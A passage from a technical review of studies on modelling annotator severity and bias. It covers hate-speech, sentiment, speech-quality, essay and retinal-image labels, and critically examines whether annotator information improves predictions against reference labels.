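The predictions were about as good when Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with ratios of raw label frequencies. Because the learned biases differed in size from these ratios, the researchers conclude that the biases contain structure beyond the frequencies. That may be true, but the similar performance is no evidence that this structure helps to predict labels.

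They acknowledge a weakness in the check. They had trained the text part of the network together with the learned biases, so that part may already contain some information about the annotators. A stricter comparison would train a network with the frequencies from the start.

### How far severity goes on its own

The simplest network that Kanclerz and colleagues tested comes closest to using a pure severity input. They attached the annotator's z-scores to the vector for the text and passed both through a single linear layer. Because the layer is linear, a given z-score shifts the prediction by the same amount whatever the text. They calculated the z-scores from training labels and tested on new texts.

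On Wikipedia comments, where the only question was whether a comment was aggressive, the z-scores raised macro F1 from 72.6 to 76.8. A learned vector of 50 numbers per annotator raised it to 79.5, so the z-scores achieved about 60% of that gain. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the network predicted ten answers and had ten z-scores per annotator. The z-scores raised its average R², the percentage of the variation in the labels that it explained, from 34.5 to 37.9, and the learned vector raised it to 41.0.

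The gain in the hate-speech corpus varied widely between questions. The z-scores raised R² from 27.2 to 38.8 on dehumanisation but made no useful difference on the questions about respect and insult. Annotators may differ more in what they call dehumanising than in what they call insulting, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

On a third dataset, newspaper comments with labels such as "hostile" and "sarcastic", the z-scores had almost no effect. For "antagonise", macro F1 went from 46.10 to 46.15, which is about what a network gets by always predicting the more common label. If the text-only network rarely came close to predicting "hostile", a modest shift for a lenient annotator would not have changed its prediction. The null result may therefore reflect a weak text model more than a lack of differences in severity.

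Kanclerz and colleagues got their best results, 81.9 on Wikipedia and 48.7 on hate speech, by putting an annotator identifier in front of the text. In that experiment they also trained the language model, which they had kept fixed in the others. Without a text-only network trained the same way, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the identifier.

#### Frequencies against learned vectors

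Deng and colleagues provide another way to isolate severity. They describe each annotator in two ways, and one of these, the average of the annotator's past labels, reflects only how often the annotator gave each label. They tested it on eight datasets, using annotators already seen in training. In some of these datasets, a test text may also have appeared in training with other people's labels.

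The table first gives the results already described, then the accuracy of the smaller version of BERT on each of their five datasets with many annotators. "Label tendencies" are biases in the first row, z-scores in the next two and label frequencies in the rest. The richer description is the linear layer in the first row and a learned vector in the others.

| Data | Text only | With label tendencies | With a richer description |
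|---|---|---|---|
| Moral tweets (macro F1) | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 |
| Aggression on Wikipedia (macro F1) | 72.6 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (R²) | 34.5 | 37.9 | 41.0 |
| Offensive tweets | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| How committed a speaker is to a claim | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 |

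Label tendencies account for a substantial part of the gain in every row, from about two fifths for the moral tweets to all of it for the offensive tweets and sentiment. The richer description helps most clearly on the moral tweets, where annotators labelled about 5,000 items each. In the sentiment data they labelled about 41 each, which is very little evidence for estimating a vector of 768 numbers.

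Some of these tendencies are not severity in the strict sense. On a five-point sentiment scale, the frequencies also reflect whether someone avoids the extremes. In the comparison of funny texts, they mostly reflect how readily someone declares a tie. The offensive tweets have only two labels, so an annotator's frequencies reduce to one number. The gain on these tweets was 1.6 percentage points, and the learned vector did no better. Even here, the network could give the description more weight for some texts than for others.

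Deng and colleagues also tested three datasets with three to six annotators each. Annotator information helped little on two of them and lowered accuracy on the third, which concerned pejorative words. In one of the datasets, annotators disagreed about only four of some 5,600 items, so there was almost no disagreement for annotator information to explain.

The same experiments show that accuracy depends on how the network receives information about the annotator. When Deng and colleagues put the annotator's identifier in front of the text, accuracy on sentiment dropped from 47.1 to 39.2. Kanclerz and colleagues, who had success with identifiers, had registered each one as a single unit so that the language model wouldn't split it, which may explain part of the difference. If adding an identifier doesn't improve a network's predictions, that is therefore weak evidence that the annotators are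 alike.

### Annotators without past labels

Deng and colleagues repeated the test with new annotators, and the gains disappeared. On sentiment, the text-only network scored 43.9, compared with 37.0 when label frequencies were added and 40.8 with learned vectors. On the other four large datasets, the annotator descriptions made little difference or lowered scores by up to about 1.5 points. One would expect this if the networks had learned the habits of particular people.

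Demographic information might fill the gap if people of the same age or education tend to be equally severe. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with the open language model Llama 3 8B. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. The model received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an annotator identifier, or with both. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points.

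For new texts labeled by familiar annotators, demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks, but identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifier made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither helped to any useful degree.

Orlikowski and colleagues then checked which annotators' labels the model predicted better with demographics. The improvement was largest for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for those who shared a common combination. The model had apparently used the rare combinations as identifiers. In an experiment with familiar annotators, demographics can therefore look informative when they only identify the annotator.

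The annotators were all in the United States. Not every experiment agrees with these results. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions, while identifiers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. The results may differ because of the datasets or the networks. Using a person's labels is the safer way to estimate their severity. A new annotator could first label a few shared items, as annotators did in the Polish emotion study of Miłkowski and colleagues, where about six texts per person seemed to be enough.

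Orlikowski and colleagues also compared the predicted spread of labels on each text with the real spread. Identifiers helped much more on texts that people disagreed about than on other texts. This fits the theory that severity matters most for borderline items.

### The 2025 shared task

A shared task is a competition in which teams work on the same data and submit predictions for labels that only the organisers have. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on one about learning from disagreement. In one part, teams predicted what particular annotators had said about new items. All these annotators had also contributed training labels. Here are the errors of the overall winner, Opt-ICL, and of a baseline that always gave the most frequent label in the training data:

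| Dataset | Number of annotators | Winner's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, on a scale from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.119 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.270 | 0.345 |

For the two rating scales, the error is the average distance from the annotator's label as a fraction of the scale. For the other two, it is the share of wrong predictions.

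The baseline, which used neither the text nor the annotator, ranked above five of the nine teams overall. On irony, only the winner beat it by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made irony difficult. That can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues got their biggest improvement on data with 1,481 annotators, who had each labelled far fewer items.

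The winning team trained a large language model on the data and then gave it as many of the annotator's earlier labels as possible as input, along with the labelled texts. These examples produced large gains, while demographics had a negligible effect. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model, but it had not tested the model on new annotators, so the model may have used these traits to identify annotators too.

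The competition doesn't isolate severity, because an annotator's past answers show both how often they say "yes" and which texts they say it about. A baseline that predicted each annotator's most frequent label would have been a useful addition. On the two datasets with four annotators, the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations for their labels. One team reported that the explanations made individual preferences clearer, such as one annotator's preference for high ratings.

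*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of data, with four annotators who gave both labels and explanations. The annotators differed in how often they used each label. One chose "neutral" most often and "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, least often. A classifier identified which of the four had written a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, and its accuracy rose to 96% when it used the average of 50. Most of this probably reflects writing style, but severity is also a tendency that is hard to detect from a single answer and becomes clear over many.

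Chen and colleagues found that training a separate version of a language model on each annotator's answers worked better than putting 50 of those answers into the input of a model without that training. This is compatible with the shared task's result, because the winner used both methods.

None of these systems can predict an annotator's labels perfectly. If annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, as in the work that Xu and Jurgens cite, the hidden labels contain noise that no description of the annotator can predict.

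### When the annotator also wrote the item

An early warning about annotator identifiers came from Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They used three datasets in which crowd workers had written the items themselves, such as a multiple-choice question with its answers. Adding the writer's identifier to the input of BERT raised accuracy on all three:

| Dataset | Without identifier | With identifier | p-value |
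|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 52.2 | 56.4 | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6 | 55.3 | 0.12 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 82.9 | 84.5 | 0.0000005 |

The second improvement could easily be due to chance. The other two are real but have little to do with severity. These annotators wrote the items, and their habits shaped the wording of the questions and of the right and wrong answers, so the identifier provided information about the item itself.

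BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. It recognised the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. Geva and colleagues also tested models on examples by writers who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on examples from five groups of less productive writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed.

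To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers in turn and moved between 10% and 30% of each one's items from the test data to the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining items quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but changed only marginally on MNLI. Difficulty alone cannot explain the large gains, because the remaining questions were no easier than before.

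Something similar can happen when annotators only label. In Ren and colleagues' data, the annotators fell into clusters that had labelled different tweets, so part of the improvement could come from what can be inferred about the tweet from the annotator's identity. Assigning tweets to annotators at random removes this possibility.

### Better predictions without better labels for items

Even with random assignment, a method can predict individual labels more accurately without using the items at all. In the sentiment data of Deng and colleagues, always predicting an annotator's most frequent label was right 49.5% of the time, while BERT, which read the text but had no information about the annotator, was right 47.1% of the time. Always predicting the most frequent label ignores the text, so it would be useless for finding negative texts.

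Under the Rasch model, this effect can be large. Suppose half the comments are at −1 logit and half at 1, and half the annotators have a severity of −2 and half of 2. A program that ignores the comments and predicts "yes" for every lenient annotator and "no" for every severe one is right 84% of the time. A program that places every comment perfectly but has no information about the annotators is right only 61% of the time, so it ranks far below the first on this kind of test.

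The problem remains even when all the networks being compared read the text. A researcher could add each annotator's severity to the output of a trained text-only network without changing the network itself. The predictions of individual labels would improve, but the network's estimate for each comment would stay the same. Ren and colleagues got good results from raw label frequencies, which suggests that much of the benefit of their learned biases could also come without better estimates of the comments.

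They also tested how well the networks predicted consensus labels, using the averaged predictions for all 23 annotators. The network with biases, trained only on individual labels, did about as well as a text-only network trained on consensus labels. The network with a linear layer per annotator, which had been best at predicting individuals, did substantially worse than both, since many annotators had never labelled anything like the tweet in question.

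Ren and colleagues see this as a warning about consensus labels, because a network can predict them well while hiding real differences between people. But many applications need a single label for each text, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach has no strong method for producing one. For that purpose, the biases did not measurably help, and the linear layers made the results worse. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the biases improved the labels, however, because most of the consensus labels came from only three or four people and still contained those people's severity.

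## Experiments judged against a reference label

Researchers test whether annotator information improves an item's label by comparing the network's output with a reference label. The consensus of three or four people is a weak reference because it reflects how severe those people are. A score estimated from the same crowd and corrected for severity is somewhat better. A true label that the researchers built into the data, or a judgment from people outside the crowd, is better still.

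Annotator information can also improve a network's labels for reasons other than severity. Training on individual labels gives the network several labels per item instead of one average. Describing the annotators adds parameters, and some methods help by giving careless annotators less weight. Shuffling the annotators' identities would be a good control, because it keeps the extra labels and parameters but removes the information about severity.

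### Severity-corrected scores in Berkeley

Kennedy and colleagues tested their networks on comments held out of training. The reference was each comment's hatefulness score from the many-facet Rasch model, already adjusted for the annotators' estimated severity. One design uses a severity input to predict the ten answers and then converts them into a score, while the other predicts the score directly from the text. Errors are in logits. The root mean squared error gives more weight to large errors than the mean absolute error does.

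| Language model | What the network predicts | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | Ten answers, options treated as unordered | 1.117 | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Ten answers, options treated as ordered | 1.126 | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Corrected score | 1.078 | 0.861 | 0.839 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | Ten answers, options treated as ordered | 1.286 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
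| Universal Sentence Encoder | Corrected score | 1.245 | 0.969 | 0.792 |

With RoBERTa, predicting the ten answers gives a slightly lower absolute error and a slightly higher correlation than predicting the score directly. Direct prediction gives a lower root mean squared error, which is unsurprising because its training minimises squared error. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, an older language model that the researchers kept fixed, direct prediction is better on all three measures.

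Both designs use severity information, since direct prediction is trained on severity-corrected targets, so the comparison has no control without it. The designs also differ in outputs, loss and training data. The severity input seems to have no large advantage over target correction here, but the table doesn't show how much either improves on uncorrected labels.

The small differences may not mean much, because the published table has some inconsistencies. For Google's toxicity classifier, which Kennedy and colleagues used as a benchmark, it gives a mean absolute error of 1.904 and a root mean squared error of 1.557, but mean absolute error can't exceed root mean squared error on the same data. The table also lists exactly the same number of parameters for all three RoBERTa networks, although one that predicts ten answers needs more outputs than one that predicts a single score.

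The reference scores contain errors too. With a reliability of 0.94 and a standard deviation of about 2.06 logits, a typical comment's score is off by about 0.5, so even a network that predicted the true scores perfectly would have a root mean squared error of about 0.5. Some of these errors may also be the same in the training and test data. If the Rasch model underestimates the severity of the people who labelled a certain kind of comment, those comments' scores will be too low in both, and a network that repeats the mistake will look accurate. The heavily reviewed reference comments would make a better test, because differences in severity nearly cancel out across so many labels.

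An appendix figure in the paper comes closer to an ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its effect. It plots the performance of several versions of the ten-answer network. The label "Sev" marks versions with a severity input, and other labels mark versions that treat the options as ordered or give the reference comments less weight. Isolating the effect of severity would require comparing two versions that differ only in "Sev". The discussion of the figure is about how many random sets of answers to draw per comment, with the benefit leveling off at 16 or 32, and includes no conclusion about severity.

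Sachdeva and colleagues later wrote that adding severity as an input "can improve performance", because the network can then train on individual labels while taking the annotator into account. This is a reasonable expectation, but their paper reports no experiment with such a network. It analyses the labels and the annotators' agreement and demographics.

### Essay marks when the annotators change

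Uto and Okano tested whether target correction makes a network less dependent on who marked the training essays. They recruited 38 native English speakers through Mechanical Turk to mark 1,805 school essays on one topic. Each essay received marks from four people on a five-point scale, and each person marked around 195 essays.

The researchers then made ten training sets by choosing one of the four marks for each essay at random. They trained a separate network on each set and compared the predictions of all 45 pairs of networks for the same essays. If the choice of annotators did not matter, the predictions would agree. Agreement was higher with target correction than with the raw marks on all four measures, including correlation, and for every type of network they tried.

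The test shows that the marks became more stable, which doesn't mean they became more accurate. For example, networks that had all learned to reward long essays would agree closely with one another. The essays have original marks from outside this crowd, which correlated with the new marks at 0.675 on average. Comparing the networks' predictions with those original marks would test accuracy more directly.

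Target correction also used additional labels. Uto and Okano estimated each annotator's severity from all the marks, then used it to correct the single mark per essay in each training set. One mark per essay would have left no overlap between annotators from which to estimate severity. The corrected networks therefore drew indirectly on marks that the uncorrected ones never received. The result is just as useful to someone who has all four marks, but a fair comparison would also include a network trained on the average of those marks.

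Part of the reduction in root mean squared error could also come from shrinkage. A quality estimate based on one mark lies closer to the average than the mark itself, so predictions learned from such estimates vary less. But shrinking all predictions by the same factor would not raise their correlation with the reference label, so the improvement in correlation is better evidence that the correction worked.

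### Average ratings of synthetic speech

In speech research the usual reference is the average rating from the same crowd, with no correction for severity. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *MOS-Bias* that men consistently rated speech samples higher than women did. The gap was widest for poor speech and shrank as quality improved, and simple calibration did not easily remove it. A network with a learned vector for each gender predicted ratings more accurately, both overall and for each gender. A constant shift can't reproduce a gap that changes with quality, so these results support giving the model a description of the annotator that can interact with the item. But the ratings still come from listeners, so the improvement shows a better fit to their opinions, not to an independent standard of quality.

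#### Removing the bias network

Leng and colleagues tested the effect of annotator information by removing the bias part of MBNet and keeping only the mean part, which predicts the average rating. The data came from a 2018 competition between 38 speech systems, with four ratings per sample. They also compared MBNet with MOSNet, an earlier network trained only on average ratings, and tested all three models on data from a 2016 competition.

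The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the network puts the samples or systems in exactly the same order as the reference.

| Network | Samples, 2018 | Systems, 2018 | Systems, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSNet | 0.611 | 0.922 | 0.862 |
| MBNet without the bias part | 0.633 | 0.934 | 0.916 |
| MBNet | 0.647 | 0.949 | 0.920 |

The bias part accounts for a little over half of MBNet's advantage over MOSNet in ranking the 2018 systems. On the 2016 systems, it accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.058 advantage. The rest comes from other changes, such as a better architecture for the mean part. These figures are averages over ten training runs, but the published results don't include the variation between runs, so a difference of 0.004 could easily be noise.

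Reference scores for systems depend less on annotator severity than those for individual samples, because each system in the 2018 test data has about 105 samples and 420 ratings, so differences in severity largely cancel out. The improvement from 0.934 to 0.949 for systems is therefore some evidence that annotator information helped the network judge the speech itself, although there were only 38 systems to rank.

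Extra parameters are unlikely to explain the improvement, because MBNet discards the bias part before making its predictions. Leng and colleagues also found that making MOSNet 12% larger, to match MBNet, barely changed its results. The additional training labels are a more plausible alternative explanation. Without the bias part, the network trains only on average ratings, while the full version also trains on all four individual ratings. Leng and colleagues could have tested this explanation by training the bias part with random annotator identities, which would have kept the individual ratings but removed the information about severity.

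A further test shows how much annotator severity affects the reference label. When the network predicted each sample's average label using the four annotators who had labeled it, the rank correlation rose from 0.647 to 0.740. With random annotators, the correlation fell to 0.527 and the mean squared error rose from 0.426 to 0.568. If the test used four random annotators per sample and their errors were independent, the predicted biases had a standard deviation of about three quarters of a point on the five-point scale.

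#### Level and ranking in LDNet

Huang and colleagues tested different ways of choosing the reference annotator in their own version of MBNet. They compared the output of its mean part with the average prediction for all annotators in the training data. On the 2018 samples, averaging reduced the mean squared error from 0.955 to 0.615, while the rank correlation stayed almost the same, at 0.630 and 0.627. In a second dataset, with eight ratings per sample, the error fell from 0.669 to 0.492 and the rank correlation was 0.765 with both methods. This is the expected result if the choice of annotator mainly moves all predictions up or down together.

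Their own network, LDNet, ranked systems more accurately than MBNet did, but the improvement seems to come mostly from a newer feature extractor. With a feature extractor like MBNet's, LDNet's rank correlation for systems was 0.955 on the 2018 data and 0.855 on the second dataset, slightly below MBNet's 0.966 and 0.860. With the newer extractor, it reached 0.976 and 0.871. Every version of LDNet received the annotator's identity, so these results do not show what the identity contributes.

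Adding the imaginary "mean listener" to the training data raised the rank correlation for systems from 0.870 to 0.886 on the second dataset, but only from 0.976 to 0.979 on the 2018 data. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger improvement to the eight ratings per sample, which make the averages more reliable, an explanation based on noise rather than severity. They also report a rank correlation of only 0.266 for MOSNet on the second dataset, but they used a version trained on older data, so the comparison is not a fair test of annotator information.

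*Unifying Listener Scoring Scales* (2025) objects to averaging in MBNet and LDNet. Ratings from 1 to 5 only give an order, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, so the average rating may not be meaningful. If the objection is right, it applies to the reference labels as well as the predictions.

*Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks* (2021) notes that speech-quality networks, including ones that learn listeners' biases, tend to generalise poorly to other listening tests. MBNet's bias part contributed very little on the 2016 data, which is consistent with this.

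### Planted errors

In a simulation, researchers add errors of their own design to labels they know are correct. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits in *Who Said What* (2017). A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. Its error rate rose to 2.29% when they replaced half of the training labels with random wrong ones, and to only 8.23% when they replaced 80%. Even with 80% replaced, the right digit was still the most frequent label for images of each digit, at 20%, compared with about 9% for each wrong digit.

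Without information about annotators, a network can therefore remove much random error, but not systematic error, such as a crowd's habit of labelling 4s as 9s.

Rodrigues and Pereira planted systematic errors in 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats, half of them for training. They simulated five annotators with these habits:

| Annotator | Calls a dog a dog | Calls a cat a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
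| 2 | 90% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% |

The third annotator labels each image cat or dog with equal probability, and the fourth is extremely lenient about what counts as a dog. If all five annotators labelled an image, a majority vote would mislabel about 25% of cats as dogs but only 7% of dogs as cats. The vote therefore only partly removes the effect of the fourth annotator's leniency, and a network trained on the majority labels would learn the remaining bias.

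The next table gives the percentage of new images that the networks classified correctly, averaged over 30 runs. The last column uses labels from a real crowd of Mechanical Turk workers, who sorted 1,000 photographs from the LabelMe collection into eight kinds of scene, such as forest or street. Each photograph had about 2.5 labels, and the workers were right 69% of the time on average. Rodrigues and Pereira tested the networks on 1,688 other photographs with trusted labels.

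| Training method | Dogs and cats, simulated annotators | Scenes, real annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| Labels corrected by Dawid and Skene's method | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Separate output for each annotator, then a vote | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| Crowd layer with weights | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Crowd layer with weights and biases | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Crowd layer with full matrices | 80.3 | 83.2 |
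| True labels | 84.9 | 90.0 |

Full matrices closed about two thirds of the gap between majority vote and true labels in the simulation, and about half of it for the scenes. The entries of the learned matrices also correlated strongly with the planted error rates, so the crowd layer had learned the annotators' error patterns correctly.

The experiments provide less support for a single severity per annotator. Rodrigues and Pereira generated the simulated labels from confusion matrices, which favours the version with matrices. They describe a version for categories that uses only biases, but their tables list biases only in combination with weights. Adding the biases to the weights raised accuracy by 0.2 points for dogs and cats and 0.8 for scenes, less than the standard deviation between runs. The eight scene categories have no natural order, so an annotator who confuses coast with open country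 is neither severe nor lenient.

Much of the improvement may come from using individual labels. The networks with a separate output for each annotator follow a method from Guan and colleagues. They do not correct any annotator's bias before the vote, but in the simulation they achieve 7.6 of the 8.9 points that the best crowd layer gains over majority vote. Individual labels also contain information about annotators' reliability, which a majority vote discards.

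### Real crowds and outside labels

Rodrigues and Pereira's third experiment involves something closer to severity. Workers marked the names of people, places, organisations and other things in 5,985 newspaper sentences. On 3,250 other sentences with trusted labels, a network trained on the true labels found 74% of the names, but one trained on the workers' majority vote found only 46%. The workers had apparently overlooked many names, so as a group they were severe about what to mark.

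With weights alone, the crowd layer found 47% of the names, and 71% of the words it marked as names were correct. Adding biases raised the share of names found to 61%, lowered the share of correct markings to 60%, and raised the F1 score from 0.57 to 0.61. The biases made the network more lenient, which was the right direction for this crowd. But lowering the threshold for marking a name has a similar effect, so the higher F1 score does not prove that the network became better at telling names from other words.

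#### Movie reviews with a bias alone

The clearest test of a constant bias is Rodrigues and Pereira's experiment with movie reviews. Workers read a review and guessed how many points out of ten its writer had given the film. The researchers trained a network on 1,500 reviews with about five guesses each. For the other 3,506 reviews, they compared the network's predictions with the writers' actual ratings, which don't depend on the crowd.

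| Training method | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the workers' guesses | 1.215 | 31.5 |
| Weighting workers by consistency | 1.201 | 33.0 |
| Separate output for each worker, then an average | 1.270 | 26.8 |
| Crowd layer with a scale | 1.228 | 30.6 |
| Crowd layer with a scale and a bias | 1.163 | 37.1 |
| Crowd layer with a bias only | 1.130 | 39.3 |
| Real ratings | 1.050 | 46.0 |

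Learning one bias per worker closed about half of the gap between training on the crowd's averages and training on the real ratings. The learned biases correlated highly with the workers' true biases, calculated from the real ratings.

The comparisons in the table make the other explanations less likely. Weighting workers by consistency, which targets noise, helps only slightly. The separate outputs use the same individual guesses and have many more parameters, but they do worse than the simple average. Each worker gave about 54 guesses, which is little data for fitting a separate output. A scale is also one number per worker, but it does not help. The improvement therefore depends on the kind of correction, not just on additional labels or parameters.

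It is less clear whether the network got better at ranking the reviews. The bias lowered the mean squared error by about 0.25, but removing a constant error of half a point from every prediction would do the same. Such an error could arise if the workers who labelled the most reviews were unusually generous, because they influence an average of all the guesses more than they influence a network that learns a bias for each worker. Rodrigues and Pereira do not report the correlation between predictions and real ratings, which would distinguish a better ranking from a better overall level.

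The workers' biases may also be especially simple in this task. Everyone estimated the same number on the same ten-point scale, and the right answer existed before they started, unlike with questions about hate speech or morality.

### Doctors grading eye images

Guan and colleagues used the most carefully made reference labels. Doctors graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, on a five-point scale from no disease to the most advanced form. The training data had 126,522 images and grades from 54 ophthalmologists, some still in training. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 71% of the time.

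Three retina specialists graded all 3,547 test images and discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. The researchers removed from the training data all grades by anyone who had graded test images, so no annotator contributed to both the reference and the training labels. However, the specialists could still share habits with other doctors.

The baseline network learned the average opinion of the doctors who had graded each image. The second network had 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others. For a new image, it averaged the 31 predictions. A third network gave the doctors different weights in this average. It learned the weights by combining the predictions for doctors who had not graded an image to match the grades of those who had.

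The first two columns of results give percentages of wrong answers. "Referable disease" means moderate or worse disease. The last column is the chance that the network gives a random image with referable disease a higher score than a random image without it, so it depends only on how the network ranks the images.

| Network | Wrong on the five grades | Wrong on referable disease | Correct ranking |
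|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 23.83 | 9.92 | 97.11 |
| Average opinion, labels re-estimated from doctors' reliability | 23.74 | 10.12 | 97.00 |
| Separate doctors, equal weights | 21.86 | 9.75 | 97.28 |
| Separate doctors, learned weights | 20.58 | 9.07 | 97.45 |

Modelling the doctors separately reduced errors on the five grades by about 2 percentage points, and the learned weights reduced them by another 1.3. The ranking improved much less, partly because it was already close to perfect. But this pattern would also appear if the doctors differed mainly in where they drew the lines between grades.

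The experiment does not isolate the effect of severity. Each doctor has a separate output layer with about 10,000 parameters, which can represent severity, a preference for the middle grades or difficulty with certain images. The learned weights are higher for doctors whose predictions help to match other doctors' grades, so they mostly reflect reliability. Averaging 31 outputs may also reduce noise even if the outputs capture nothing about the individual doctors. Randomly dividing the grades among 31 imaginary doctors would have tested this.

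Guan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the amount of information in the labels, because predicting each doctor's grade constrains the network more than predicting an average. Another of their results supports this explanation. When they trained the baseline on five grades instead of a yes-or-no label for referable disease, its error on the yes-or-no question fell from 11.27% to 9.92%. This improved performance on that question more than modelling the doctors did, even with learned weights, and it required no information about who gave each grade.

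They also adjusted every network, including the baseline, for the different frequencies of the grades in the training and test images. The adjustment adds a constant to each grade's logit, so it is mathematically similar to changing the reference annotator. Because the baseline was adjusted too, the remaining advantage of the networks that model each doctor separately probably comes from more than correcting the overall level of the grades. For the movie reviews, such a correction might explain the whole advantage.

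## Observations of annotators and rating systems in use

A severity input gives the network one number per annotator. This assumes that an annotator is equally severe about every question and every kind of item, and stays that way over time. Differential severity is severity that changes with the question, the time or the group an item concerns. Change over time is known as drift. The many-facet Rasch model can allow for differential severity with an extra term, *d*:

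ln( *p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁ ) = θ − δ − ( α + *d* ) − τₖ

Here α is the annotator's usual severity, and *d* is their additional severity in a particular circumstance, such as on one question. Suppose an annotator is one logit more severe than average about insults and one logit more lenient about threats. If their batch contains as many insults as threats, their estimated severity will be close to zero, and using that estimate as a model input will not correct for either error in the labels.

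Mignemi and colleagues warn that it may be unrealistic to assume an annotator's severity is constant. Their model gives each annotator a separate severity for each question and each subject. It also lets severity depend on the previous item, because people may compare an essay with the one they have just read. If items arrive in random order, these comparisons mostly add noise, but severity towards a particular question or group doesn't average out in the same way.

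Drift is hard to study in a typical crowd project because annotators work so briefly; the median annotator in Berkeley worked for only 49 minutes. Organisations that collect ratings for months provide a better test.

### Reviewers of an AI interviewer

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. They scored nine areas, such as pause length, audio quality and frozen video, and the researchers averaged the scores into one index. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B scored about half of each batch from 21 May, and reviewer C scored part of one batch.

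A recording's batch explained 1.4% of the variance in the index. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. In the batches they shared, reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's. Reviewer identity mattered less for the other two measures. It raised the explained variance from 5.1% to 8.1% for the reviewers' overall impression, and from 1.6% to 2.1% for critical failures, such as a lost connection.

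B's arrival hid most of the system's improvement in the raw scores. Between 9 May and 10 August, the index rose by 0.48 standard deviations after adjustment for the reviewers, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because B's lower scores pulled it down by 0.34. A network trained on the raw scores would have learned little difference in quality between the earlier and later interviews.

#### Why one adjustment per reviewer fails

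The gap between A and B depended on the question. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on pauses but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, and the two largely agreed on frozen video. Adding 0.79 standard deviations to all of B's scores would still leave them 0.61 below A's on pauses and put them 0.66 above A's on conversation structure. B was stricter on the graded questions but more lenient on critical failures, flagging 2.2 percentage points fewer than A within the same batches.

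Zhang and Esposito therefore reject a single leniency adjustment and estimate each reviewer's effect separately for each area. They argue that with a single adjustment, the area with the lowest adjusted score might just be the one where reviewer B is strictest, and the firm might repair the wrong part of the system.

They attribute the pattern to the type of question. Deciding how long a pause is too long takes more judgment than deciding whether the video froze. This is plausible, although the evidence comes mainly from one pair of reviewers. Reviewers also have few chances to disagree when faults are rare, and the median area received full marks in more than 90% of recordings. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because conversation structure lost marks more often than any other area and the reviewers still nearly agreed on it.

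The obvious remedy for a network that predicts answers to several questions is to give it a separate severity for each question. Kanclerz and colleagues did something similar by giving their network ten z-scores per annotator. The drawback is that each severity is then estimated from fewer labels.

#### Changes between batches

The gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared. Zhang and Esposito found more variation than chance would produce (p = 0.01), but no trend. The published gaps and standard errors suggest that the true gap varied by about 0.1 standard deviations from batch to batch, which is small compared with its average of 0.77. A constant adjustment for the index is therefore a reasonable approximation over several months, but it could be misleading for any single batch.

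The comparison can only detect changes in one reviewer relative to the other. If both had gradually become more lenient, the interviewing system would have appeared to improve. Reviewers could check for this by rescoring some old recordings without being told when they were made.

### Language models as annotators of hate speech

Researchers increasingly use language models as annotators. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine of them the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They compared the models with people on 70 reference comments that each had more than 200 human reviews. In the Rasch model, they fixed the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, to put each language model's severity on the same scale as the human annotators'.

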